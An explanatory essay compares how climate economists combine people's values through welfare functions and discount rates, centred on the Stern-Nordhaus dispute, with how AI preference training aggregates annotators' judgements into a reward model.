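# What climate economics learned about combining people's values, and what AI alignment can borrow

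## What climate models and AI training each add up

Climate economists weigh the cost of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions against the harm that the cuts prevent. The people who pay are mostly not the people who benefit. Some are rich and some are poor, and many of those who would benefit are not yet born. AI alignment, the work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as people want, involves a similar difficulty, because a company that trains one model for millions of users has to choose one standard of good behaviour even though the users disagree about it. Economists and AI developers both combine many people's interests or judgements into a single score, then look for the policy or model that scores highest.

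Suppose a government can spend $1 million on cutting emissions this year to prevent $10 million of flood damage in 2126, in today's prices. Suppose also that scientists have settled every factual question, including how rich people will be by then (four times as rich as now). Someone who thinks a dollar lost in 2126 matters as much as a dollar lost today will want the government to pay. Someone who puts the living first, or who thinks a loss hurts less when the victim is rich, may disagree. Neither has made a mistake about the flood, so more data will not resolve their disagreement. A market interest rate is a fact, but letting it decide the matter is a value judgement, and so is deferring to an opinion poll. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same point about machines that learn from human behaviour: what people do or believe cannot establish what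 anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken.

### From the economy to one number

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, emissions and the climate to compare policies. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first published in the early 1990s. In the model, people consume some of each year's output and invest the rest. Production releases carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air and raises the temperature. Warming does damage that leaves people in later years with less to consume. A formula then combines consumption across all years into one number.

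Kelleher, in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*, distinguishes what is feasible from what is valuable. Technology and climate science determine which paths of consumption are feasible, and only the formula at the end ranks them from best to worst.

The social cost of carbon (SCC), the present money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of CO2, is calculated with the same models. Kelleher describes the calculation as three runs. The economist first scores the future as it would unfold without new climate policy. The second run adds one tonne of CO2 in the first year, with everything else unchanged, and the economist records how far the score drops. The third run leaves out the extra tonne and instead lowers first-year consumption by one dollar. The SCC is the first drop divided by the second. If the tonne lowers the score by 200 units and the dollar lowers it by one,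 the SCC is $200, and by that formula any measure that avoids a tonne for less than $200 is worth taking. The figure holds only for small changes. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) point out in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* that multiplying it by a very large quantity of emissions understates the harm.

### The social welfare function

Economists call the formula at the end of the chain a social welfare function: it turns everyone's wellbeing into one number by which they rank outcomes. The standard version is

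W = the sum, over every year t and every person, of U(c) / (1 + δ)^t

where c is what that person consumes in that year, and U converts consumption into wellbeing:

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln c when η = 1

When the future is uncertain, economists average U over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Very few models follow individual people. Zito Guerriero and colleagues report that most use average consumption for the whole world, which treats everyone alive in a given year as equally rich. The formula is still used routinely. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds an AI sector to DICE and keeps its objective, the discounted, population-weighted utility of consumption per person.

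The Greek letters stand for ethical judgments. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing is discounted only because it comes later. At Nordhaus's value of 1.5%, wellbeing in 2126 counts for about 23% of what it would count for today. At Nicholas Stern's value of 0.1%, it counts for about 90%. Their dispute is the most famous in the field. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, liken the choice of δ to a view on the death penalty. They argue that reasonable people differ about it and that there is no objectively correct value for research to find.

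Inequality aversion, η, is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Heal and Millner explain it with a leaky transfer, in which a rich person gives a dollar to someone who consumes half as much and part of the dollar is lost. The transfer is worth making if at least half the dollar arrives when η = 1, or at least a quarter when η = 2. The general threshold is (1/2)^η. At η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so even a small leak makes the transfer a net loss. As η grows without limit, only the poorest person counts.

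In the standard formula, η sets three things at once: how much a poor person's loss outweighs a rich person's today, how much the losses of a richer future generation count, and how much weight bad outcomes get relative to good ones when the future is uncertain. The formula therefore can't represent someone who cares a great deal about poverty now but is fairly relaxed about risk. Zito Guerriero and colleagues note that economists have built more general formulas that separate the three, and that whether to separate them is itself an ethical question.

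With η = 1, a dollar lost by someone four times as rich counts for a quarter of a dollar today, so the flood's $10 million of damage counts for $2.5 million. A δ of 0.1% reduces that to about $2.3 million, so the government should spend its $1 million. If δ is 1.5% instead, the damage counts for about $560,000, and the government should not spend the money. It also should not if δ stays at 0.1% but η is 2, because the damage then counts for about $570,000. The flood is the same in all three cases, but the decision changes with δ and η. This supports the conclusion of Zito Guerriero and colleagues that estimates of the SCC are never value-neutral.

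A further judgement, outside the formula, is how to get from a ranking of outcomes to a decision. Most climate economists recommend whichever feasible path scores highest, but Kelleher stresses that nothing in the economics obliges them to. As an example of a different approach, Kelleher cites the economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya, who would first define the rights of future generations and then maximise the score within the limits those rights set.

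### Training an AI model on people's choices

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. It can then produce both good and bad answers. In preference training, the developer then adjusts the model using people's choices between pairs of its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual steps.

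First, people whom the field calls annotators read a request and two possible answers, and pick the better one. Next, the developer fits a reward model to the choices, which means giving each answer a score r so that the gaps between scores match how often people prefer one answer to the other. In the common version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

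Equal scores correspond to an even split, and a one-point lead for A to about 73% of people choosing A. The reward model also has to score answers that no annotator read, because the annotators' choices cover only a small fraction of what a language model might write. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

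Some developers also write a document, such as a constitution or model specification, that describes how the model should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes one method, Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers and the developer then trains it on the revisions. Written principles don't remove the problem of combining people's values, because somebody has to choose the principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat a constitution as the same problem "one level up".

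Each of these procedures combines many people's judgements or interests into one objective, then optimises it. In an IAM the objective is the welfare function W, and in preference training it is the reward model. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model is no longer just estimation, because the single score fixes a trade-off between their views whether or not anyone chose it. They compare this to voting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is closer to climate economics. It applies the tools of welfare economics to AI systems whose decisions affect several people, and derives training methods that maximise the sum of people's utilities while limiting the harm to any person or group. The comparison between a reward model and an IAM's welfare function is an inference from how the two work, and the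 likeness is only partial.

An economist writes W by hand and can state its ethical parameters in a single line, whereas a developer estimates the reward model from data, and no one can read an η off it. W also includes people who never answered a question, such as the unborn, while a reward model reflects its annotators, whoever its answers later affect. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists put their effort into specifying and estimating the objective, while engineers typically take the objective as given and work on how to reach it. Taking the objective as given works for a thermostat, but much less well for preference training, where the objective itself is in dispute.

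Even so, climate models and AI training are both biased towards moral theories that maximise a total. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its total reward over time, fits such theories, including utilitarianism, more easily than theories built on rights. Pearce, Barbier and Markandya had to add rights to the climate calculation from outside for much the same reason.

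### Two theorems about adding people up

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no procedure can turn people's rankings into a group ranking and meet five mild-looking conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of rankings, always produce a consistent order, and rank one option above another whenever everyone does. It must not let one person's preferences always prevail, and it must order any two options by looking only at how people rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three voters who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority voting produces no consistent order here, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The theorem uses only rankings because Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's.

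Climate economists compare how strongly different people feel, which Arrow thought meaningless, and this is how W escapes his theorem. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if we can measure each person's strength of feeling, unless we can also compare it between people, as the leaky transfer assumes. Preference training has less information, because a choice between two answers records which one a person prefers but not how strongly. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's result to RLHF and shows that a rule that meets the other conditions must let a single annotator make every decision. In practice, a developer gives up one of the conditions, usually without saying which.

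*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives a more encouraging result about gambles, meaning options whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that what is good for each person and what is good overall both follow the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Suppose also that a gamble is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Then overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The proof also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes, and it does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights.

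This is the best justification anyone has for adding the terms in W. It does not determine δ, and a δ above zero gives people less weight the later they live. Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and need not measure wellbeing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory offered one, so Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities. If Greaves is right, the objection is mostly about words. The assumption that people share the same probabilities seems a more serious weakness for both climate policy and AI, where people disagree about facts as well as values.

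### Interests, moral views and factual beliefs

Suppose three people vote against a carbon tax. One is a coal miner who would lose their job, another thinks today's poor should come before future generations, and the third expects warming to be mild. The first is voting on an interest, the second on a moral view, and the third on a belief about the facts. There is no reason to combine interests, moral views and factual beliefs in the same way.

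These three enter an IAM at different places. The miner's loss lowers somebody's c, the second voter's opinion bears on δ and η, and the third voter's bears on the links from emissions to temperature and damage. Interests should be weighed, and losses perhaps compensated. People with different moral views need a fair way to settle on one policy, which is why Heal and Millner propose giving every view about δ some weight. Beliefs about facts can be wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Pooling beliefs can still be sensible, for reasons of accuracy rather than fairness. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to get it right, and they judge independently, then the majority of a large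 group is almost certainly right.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accordingly lists preferences, judgements about propositions and probabilities as different things to aggregate, each with its own literature. Preference training tends to mix them. An annotator may pick an answer because it is useful, because the other one seems immoral, or because they wrongly believe it is accurate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* imagines a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence about what users would enjoy but very poor evidence about whether the model should write the stories. The usual dataset contains only the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one, so a developer who wants to handle each of the three kinds of difference in its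 own way has to collect annotators' reasons as well, or ask separate questions from the start.

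## The discount rate and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

In the flood example, the values of δ and η decided whether the government should spend its $1 million. Economists usually combine δ, η and a forecast of growth into one yearly percentage, the discount rate. An official who compares a sea wall with a new school may see only that rate. Over a century, a difference of a few percentage points in the rate can matter more than almost everything else in the comparison.

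### The Ramsey rule

The rate follows from the welfare function W. An extra dollar for a person who consumes c in year t raises W by c^(−η) / (1 + δ)^t, because c^(−η) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings at that level of consumption. If consumption per person grows by g a year, people in year t consume (1 + g)^t times as much as people today. A dollar in year t is therefore worth this much in today's dollars:

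1 / [(1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η]^t

At a discount rate of r, the same dollar is worth 1 / (1 + r)^t. The two expressions are equal when 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, and for small rates this is very nearly

r = δ + η × g

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928. In the flood example, people become four times as rich in a century, so g is about 1.4%. With δ = 0.1% and η = 1, r is about 1.5%, so the $10 million of damage is again worth about $2.3 million today.

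The term η × g vanishes if growth stops and turns negative if people become poorer, whereas δ stays the same.

Economists can choose δ and η on ethical grounds, add a growth forecast and calculate r, or they can take r from interest rates and returns on investment and look for values of δ and η that fit. The IPCC's 1996 report gave these approaches their usual names, prescriptive and descriptive. The descriptive approach can't determine both δ and η from one observed rate. For example, Weitzman (2007) points out in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that if growth is 2%, a market rate of 6% fits δ = 2% and η = 2 just as well as it fits δ = 0 and η = 3.

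### Two rates and two policies

The British government commissioned the Stern Review from the economist Nicholas Stern, who presented it on 30 October 2006. Stern concluded that the world should immediately start spending about 1% of its output a year on cutting emissions to avoid much larger losses later. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured a slower start. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that Stern's conclusion depended decisively on combining a near-zero rate of time preference with a particular utility function, and would not hold under assumptions that match the market.

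In 1992 the economist William Cline had reached a conclusion similar to Stern's with a similarly low rate, and Nordhaus had objected then too. The table shows their values, along with Weitzman's guess at what most economists would accept. The last column gives the value today of preventing $1 million of harm 100 years from now.

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
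| Cline, 1992 | 0% | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5% | $226,000 |
| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Weitzman's typical economist | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,900 |

Stern would pay over fifty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same harm. Part of that gap is factual, because Nordhaus expected faster growth. Combining Nordhaus's δ and η with Stern's growth forecast gives a rate of 4.1% and values the harm at about $18,000. The two ethical parameters alone therefore create a fourteenfold gap, and the difference in growth forecasts widens it by a further factor of almost four. That difference would matter much less at Stern's η, because η multiplies the growth rate.

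Stern wanted to hold greenhouse gases at about 550 parts per million of CO2 equivalent. The level was about 430 at the time and 280 before industrialisation. According to Weitzman, Stern's target required emissions to fall by about 3% a year, starting more or less immediately. Nordhaus and most other modellers recommended a "climate policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and much steeper ones later. On that path, concentrations would pass 600 parts per million within a century, and warming would reach about 2.5°C and still be rising.

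The ramp comes from the discount rate. If the world aims to stay under a fixed limit at the lowest cost, the efficient carbon price rises at roughly the rate of interest. At 5.5% the price doubles every 13 years, so it can start low. At 1.4% it takes 50 years to double, so most of the effort has to come early. Stern's and Nordhaus's estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC), which in principle is the carbon price a government should charge, differed more than tenfold.

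Weitzman reduces the argument to whether the world should give up 1% of its output now to avoid losing 5% of its output in 100 years. With Stern's values, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With δ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%, it is about a tenth of the cost. Growth hardly affects Stern's result, because at η = 1 a richer world loses more dollars but each dollar counts for proportionately less. Only δ then reduces the benefit, and at 0.1% a year it does so very little. Weitzman calls this "stacking the deck", which seems a fair description of the arithmetic but doesn't settle whether η = 1 is wrong.

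### The case for market rates

If capital earns 5.5% a year, $4,700 invested today grows to about $1 million in a century. A government that spends $50,000 to prevent $1 million of harm in 100 years gives up an investment that would have grown to more than $10 million by then. Anyone who cares about the people alive at that time should prefer that they have the $10 million. On this view, a high discount rate is compatible with concern for future people, because it stops governments from spending money on their behalf in ways that do them less good than the alternatives.

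Millner and Heal returned to discounting in *Choosing the Future* (2021), a survey that presents the market approach as favorably as possible. It begins with an economy of perfect markets, in which people can buy and sell claims to consumption at any date. Patient people lend and impatient people borrow. Someone willing to lend at 3% will keep lending at a market rate of 5.5% until they would need 5.5% to give up another dollar. Everyone ends up willing to trade present for future consumption at the same rate, however patient they are, and that rate also equals the return on investment. The market rate in such an economy is therefore evidence of both what people want and what the economy can produce.

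Weitzman also thinks Cline and Stern forgot a basic lesson of economics when they set δ near zero on philosophical grounds. Economists learn early to keep their own preference for apples over oranges separate from other people's preferences. People's saving and investment seem to show that they prefer wellbeing sooner. Weitzman grants that it is hard to infer society's δ from this behaviour, but thinks a good-faith attempt to do so would have reassured the public that economists were not imposing their own values.

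Nordhaus's side could also present its method as descriptive. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), a draft paper on the latest version of DICE, sets δ and η to match market interest rates, risks and returns. Barrage and Nordhaus say this is not an argument that the existing distribution of income is desirable, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. That defence works for a forecast but less well for a recommended carbon price, because recommending a price goes beyond describing how people behave.

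### What markets leave out

Even someone who wants to use the market rate has to choose which one. Weitzman puts the long-run return on short-term US government debt at about 1% a year and the return on shares at about 7%. Standard theory recommends the higher rate for a project whose payoff rises and falls with the economy, and the lower rate for one whose payoff is unrelated to it. Beta (β) measures this link, and is 1 for the first kind of project and 0 for the second.

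Most IAMs treat climate damage as a percentage of output, which implies a β of 1 and so the 7% rate. Weitzman sees no deep reason for this and thinks modellers chose the equation because it was simple. Warming would do most of its harm outdoors, to farming, coasts and natural landscapes, and these need not prosper when computing or furniture-making does. Whether cutting emissions resembles a share or an insurance policy is partly a factual question, but it can't be answered by looking up market prices.

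The market discount rate also depends on how far in the future the benefits arrive. Millner and Heal describe research by Giglio and colleagues on housing in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can own a home indefinitely or on a lease of up to 999 years. The price difference between permanent ownership and a 100-year lease shows what buyers will pay now for the use of a home after the lease ends. Housing returned about 6% a year on average, but the rate for benefits more than a century away was only 2.6%. At 2.6%, preventing $1 million of harm in 100 years is worth about $77,000 today, sixteen times the figure at 5.5%. Housing and climate policy carry different risks, but the study suggests that a single average return misrepresents market rates, even for those who think the discount rate should come from markets.

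A more basic objection is that people not yet born don't trade. The usual answer is that parents act for their children, who will act for theirs. Millner and Heal test this with a simple model in which each generation cares about its own consumption and, at a discount, about its children's wellbeing. Suppose the discount is a half. The living generation then gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the consumption of parents, children and grandchildren, and market prices reflect those weights. If a government also counts the later generations' own preferences, with the children's at half weight and the grandchildren's at a quarter, the weights become 1, 1 and 0.75. Any government that gives later generations some direct weight will therefore discount the future less than the market does, even when the market works perfectly and parents care about their children.

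Without the direct weight, children whose parents care little about them would count for little. That is hard to defend as a principle of public policy, even though a critic could say that the direct weight counts children twice, once for their own sake and once because their parents care about them.

Millner and Heal cite a similar argument about a single life from Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, who noticed that people may care about their past as well as their future. At 60 a person might wish they had saved more at 30, but nobody can trade in the past, so prices reflect only the 30-year-old's choice. Caplin and Leahy found plausible conditions under which the market outcome is the most impatient of the outcomes that balance the wishes of a person's younger and older selves. This argument for more patience doesn't depend on a philosopher's view of what people should want.

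The opportunity-cost argument also has a gap. The people of 2126 could have $10 million instead of protection from $1 million of harm, but only if somebody invested the money, reinvested the returns for a century and handed over the proceeds. Millner and Heal note more generally that economists often approve a project if the winners could in theory compensate the losers, although such transfers are almost always infeasible. If the government would otherwise have cut taxes and people would have spent the money, the $10 million would never exist. The argument is strongest when a climate project displaces another long-term investment, such as vaccine research, and much weaker when it displaces consumption.

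### The case for counting generations equally

Stern started from the principle that a future generation, if it exists, has "the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one", which *Optimal bioenergy power generation for climate change mitigation* quotes from the Review. A child who drowns in 2126 suffers as much as a child who drowns today, and the date does not seem to make the suffering matter less. Ramsey held the same view and called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible.

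Stern's 0.1% comes from the qualification "if it exists". If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is alive to benefit in 100 years is about 90%, and δ adjusts for that risk. The implied chance of extinction within a century, about one in ten, is surprisingly high. Stern applied this reasoning only to extinction, but other events could also prevent a benefit from arriving. If they count too, the adjustment should be larger than the risk of extinction alone.

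Weitzman calls Stern's position paternalistic because it overrides the preferences people show in their own saving. But paternalism usually means interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good, and emissions harm other people. A government that stops a factory from poisoning a river isn't being paternalistic towards the factory's owner. How much I save for my retirement is my business, and is little guide to what I owe a stranger in 2126.

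A better version of the complaint is that, even if somebody has to make an ethical judgement about the future, it is not obvious that Stern has the authority to make it. Voters chose neither δ = 0.1% nor δ = 1.5%, and basing the rate on markets gives more say to people with more money to invest. Millner and Heal respond by looking for ways to combine people's different ethical views, which the next section discusses.

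### How much should the living give up?

Kenneth Arrow, who proved the voting theorem, found equal treatment of generations reasonable in itself but thought it led to intolerable demands on the living. Weitzman gives a short calculation that shows why. Imagine a family that earns a steady return r on its wealth and saves a share s of its income. Its wealth and consumption then grow at s × r a year. Putting that growth rate into the Ramsey rule gives

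s = (r − δ) / (η × r)

With δ = 0 and η = 1, the savings rate s is 100%, whatever the rate of return. The economist Partha Dasgupta made the same objection to the Stern Review in 2007. With Stern's δ and η and a return of 4%, the family should save 97.5% of its income. With Nordhaus's values and a return of 5.5%, it should save 36%.

The formula that produces the 97.5% figure assumes that saving is the only source of growth. In real economies, people also get richer because technology improves, even if no one saves more. In a standard growth model like the one inside DICE, where capital accounts for about 30% of production, even δ = 0 and η = 1 lead in the long run to a high but not absurd savings rate of about 30% if the population is stable. The 97.5% figure is therefore at least as much a reason to doubt a very simple model of the economy as a reason to doubt Stern's ethics.

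Dasgupta largely accepted Stern's δ and objected mainly to η = 1. If inequality matters, it is odd to ask people today to make large sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much richer. Increasing η to 3 while keeping Stern's δ and growth forecast raises the discount rate to 4%, and the present value of the $1 million of harm falls from $249,000 to about $20,000. Someone who does not discount future wellbeing at all can therefore get close to Nordhaus's rate by caring a lot about inequality.

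Weitzman finds a tension within the Review. Stern stressed how badly warming would hurt the world's poor, which calls for a high η, but his low discount rate depended on a low η. I think this is the most damaging criticism of the Review's numbers, because even someone who agrees with Stern that the rate is an ethical matter could conclude from it that his rate is too low. (A later section covers how η applies between rich and poor people alive at the same time.)

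Another response to Arrow is that sacrifice can be limited without a positive δ. Perhaps parents may put their own children ahead of strangers, and no generation has to impoverish itself for the next. But a δ of 1.5% also makes people in 2300 count for less than a quarter as much as people in 2200, and nobody alive today belongs to either group. If the worry is that morality is too demanding, the direct remedy is to cap what any generation must give up, much as Pearce, Barbier and Markandya would cap what the living may take.

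Peter Diamond raised a more technical difficulty in 1965. He showed that if the future has no end, no ranking of outcomes can meet three conditions at once. The first is that the ranking prefers an outcome that is better for one generation and worse for none. The second is that it is indifferent when two generations swap fortunes. The third is continuity, which here means that if a series of outcomes gets closer and closer to some final outcome, year by year, the ranking doesn't suddenly change at the end.

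The proof starts with a single benefit to the present generation and moves it to the tenth generation, then the thousandth, and so on. By the second condition, each move leaves the outcome equally good. But as the benefit moves further into the future, the outcome gets closer to one in which nobody receives it. Continuity then implies that giving the benefit to the present generation is no better than giving it to nobody, which contradicts the first condition.

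The weak point of Diamond's theorem is the continuity condition, which assumes that a benefit fades to nothing as it moves away in time. Someone who rejects pure time preference has no reason to accept that. Dropping the condition doesn't fully solve the problem, since Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later proved that no numerical formula can satisfy the other two conditions over an endless future. But any fixed yearly risk of extinction, however small, makes the expected number of future generations finite, and the adjusted sum then works. Diamond's theorem is therefore a problem for δ = 0 over an infinite future, but it doesn't support choosing 1.5% over 0.1%.

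### Weitzman's verdict

Weitzman agreed with the critics about the discount rate and partly with Stern about the policy. Weitzman thought the Review's formal model reached its conclusion by using extreme values of δ and η, and that Stern was really driven by a fear of catastrophe that the model did not capture. He considered that fear reasonable. On the evidence available in 2007, the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century was about 3% if little was done to prevent it.

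The Ramsey rule, as Stern and Nordhaus used it, relies on an expected growth rate, which hides how much a small chance of disaster matters. With Nordhaus's δ and η and consumption growing by 2% a year, a dollar certain to arrive in 100 years is worth about 0.4 cents today. With the same δ and η but a 3% chance (invented for illustration) that warming instead leaves people with only a fifth of what they consume today, the dollar's average value across both possibilities is about 17 cents, roughly forty times as much. The value rises so much because an extra dollar would bring 25 times as much wellbeing in the disaster as it does now.

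Weitzman showed formally that, because we have so little experience from which to estimate the probability of extreme disasters, the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of consumption can grow without limit. We can't set a carbon price from an infinite value, and Weitzman did not claim that we could. Weitzman's practical advice was moderate: raise the price of carbon steadily, spend serious money on detecting a runaway climate early, and plan for emergencies. Weitzman left it to later generations to judge whether Stern was right and, if so, for the right reasons.

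I find the insurance argument more persuasive than Stern's choice of η, and people who disagree about δ can still accept it. But it moves the dispute to how likely and how severe disasters would be, and there was little evidence about either.

### How Nordhaus's rate changed

Nordhaus shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2018 and kept revising DICE until near the end of his life. He died on 30 October 2026, twenty years to the day after Stern presented the Review.

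In the 2016 version of the model, the discount rate averaged 4.2% a year over 2020–2100. The 2023 draft by Barrage and Nordhaus lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5, which brought the average down to 3.9%. They made the change because market interest rates had fallen. They did not say that their views about future generations had changed, and the market approach does not require such a change to justify a lower rate.

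The published version changed the method as well. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, replace δ in the discount factor with a rate that varies over time:

δ − ½ × η² × σ² × t + β × π

The middle term allows for uncertainty about growth. σ is the uncertainty in the average growth rate, which they set at one percentage point a year. If η is 1, the term lowers the rate for harm a century away by half a percentage point, because people might be poor by then and need more provision. The last term raises the rate to account for risk. π is the extra return that investors get for bearing the risks of the whole economy, and β is the share of that risk that climate investments carry. They put π at 5% and β at 0.5.

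The result is a near-term rate of 4.5%, which falls over time. It consists of a 2% return on safe investments plus 2.5 percentage points for risk. Only the 2% corresponds to the original Ramsey rule, δ + η × g. On that measure, Nordhaus had moved from 5.5% in 2007 to within one percentage point of Stern's 1.4%, but he lowered his rate as market returns fell, not because he accepted Stern's argument. Most of the remaining gap between 4.5% and Stern's 1.4% came from a judgement about risk.

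That judgement is far from settled. In 2007 Weitzman also tried a β of 0.5, which treats climate policy as half as risky as the economy. Using returns of 1% and 7%, he got a rate of 1.7% for benefits a century away. The main difference is that Weitzman averaged what a future dollar is worth at each of the two rates, whereas Barrage and Nordhaus add half of the risk premium to the rate itself, as textbook finance does. Economists can therefore agree on β and still recommend very different rates.

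The 2024 model also produces a much higher SCC than its predecessor. Barrage and Nordhaus attribute a large part of the increase to their estimate of climate damage, which almost doubled to 3.1% of output at 3°C of warming. So evidence about harm, as well as the discount rate, contributed substantially to the model's move towards stronger climate policy.

### A moral disagreement inside a percentage

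Stern and Nordhaus agreed on the basic climate science, the form of the welfare function and the need for a price on carbon. Most of their moral disagreement was about the value of a number that looked like a technical input. Stern stated the ethical principle openly, but the tests with other values of δ and η came in a postscript to the original Review, and Weitzman found them half-hearted. He complained that readers came away thinking that standard economic analysis firmly supported Stern's conclusion, when the conclusion depended on assumptions that most economists rejected.

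The complaint applies to the higher rates too. Modellers who wrote climate damage as a percentage of output had in effect chosen a β of 1, usually without discussing it. A minister told only that economists discount at 5.5% could not have known that the figure included a view about whether people matter less because they are born later.

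## Combining many discount rates into one

A government that wants advice on the discount rate can ask hundreds of economists besides Stern and Nordhaus. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues identified 627 people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They surveyed them in 2014, and 197 replied. The median recommendation for projects lasting more than a century was 2% a year, and the mean was 2.3%. Recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the economists gave an acceptable range that included 2%.

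They disagreed much more about the ethics. For δ, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. Answers for η ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1. Millner and Heal compare two respondents with very different answers, assuming consumption grows by 2% a year. The first, with δ = 0 and η = 0, would value $1 million due in 100 years at $1 million today. The second, with δ = 6% and η = 4, would discount at 14% a year and value it at $2.

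The 2% rate applies to benefits already adjusted for risk, so it is comparable to the 2% safe return in Barrage and Nordhaus's latest model, not to their full rate of 4.5%. Economists who agree on 2% may still disagree about how much to add for risk.

Most of the answers also don't follow from the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own δ, η and growth forecast into the rule, the median rate was 3%. Some respondents had given a lower rate because growth is uncertain, or because unspoilt nature will become scarcer and more valuable. An official who put the experts' parameters into the rule would therefore value $1 million of harm in 100 years at $52,000, while one who asked the same experts for their rates would value it at $138,000.

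In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers the same questions. They identified 46 with relevant publications and heard from 29, but only 11 named a discount rate. The mean was again 2.3%, the median was 2.4%, and ten of the 11 accepted 2%. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, reports this as 91% of philosophers, but the figure covers only the 11 who named a rate. Almost all the philosophers wrote comments, and many objected to reducing the question to a few parameters. The 11 who gave a rate were probably the ones most comfortable with the economists' framework.

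The two groups also reached 2% from different values of δ and η. The working-paper version of *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, reports that 64% of the philosophers who answered chose δ = 0, against 25% of the economists. The philosophers' median η was higher, at about 1.25. With growth of 1.7% a year, the median philosopher and the median economist both arrive at a rate of 2.2%, and in a climate model their values lead to almost the same SCC, $219 and $227. Their agreement on the rate depends on the growth forecast. If growth stopped, the philosopher would value the $1 million at $928,000 and the economist at $607,000.

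### Averaging values instead of rates

The simplest way to combine Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% is to take the midpoint, 3.45%. At that rate, $1 million of harm in 100 years is worth about $34,000 today. In 1998 Weitzman proposed averaging discount factors instead. A discount factor is what one future dollar is worth today. His method is to calculate the value today at each rate, average those values, and then find the single rate that gives that average. The table shows the results for $1 million due at various dates.

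| Years from now | Value at 1.4% | Value at 5.5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $870,000 | $585,000 | $728,000 | 3.2% |
| 50 | $499,000 | $69,000 | $284,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | $249,000 | $4,700 | $127,000 | 2.1% |
| 200 | $62,000 | $22 | $31,000 | 1.8% |
| 300 | $15,400 | 11 cents | $7,700 | 1.6% |

The combined rate falls over time although neither economist's rate changes. At 5.5%, the value shrinks so fast that after a century it contributes less than 2% of the total. From then on, the average is roughly half the value at Stern's rate. That halving is equivalent to a small addition to Stern's rate, which gets smaller as the halving is spread over more years. Over 300 years, the addition is less than a quarter of a percentage point. With any set of constant rates, the combined rate eventually approaches the lowest.

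Weitzman applied the idea to a survey of more than 2,000 economists in 2001. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and a mean of about 4%. He fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them. If the rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, this curve gives a combined rate for year t of

μ / (1 + t × σ² / μ)

If people's discount rates have a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the combined rate is 4% now, 1.2% in a century and 0.5% in three centuries. The combined rate falls faster when people disagree more.

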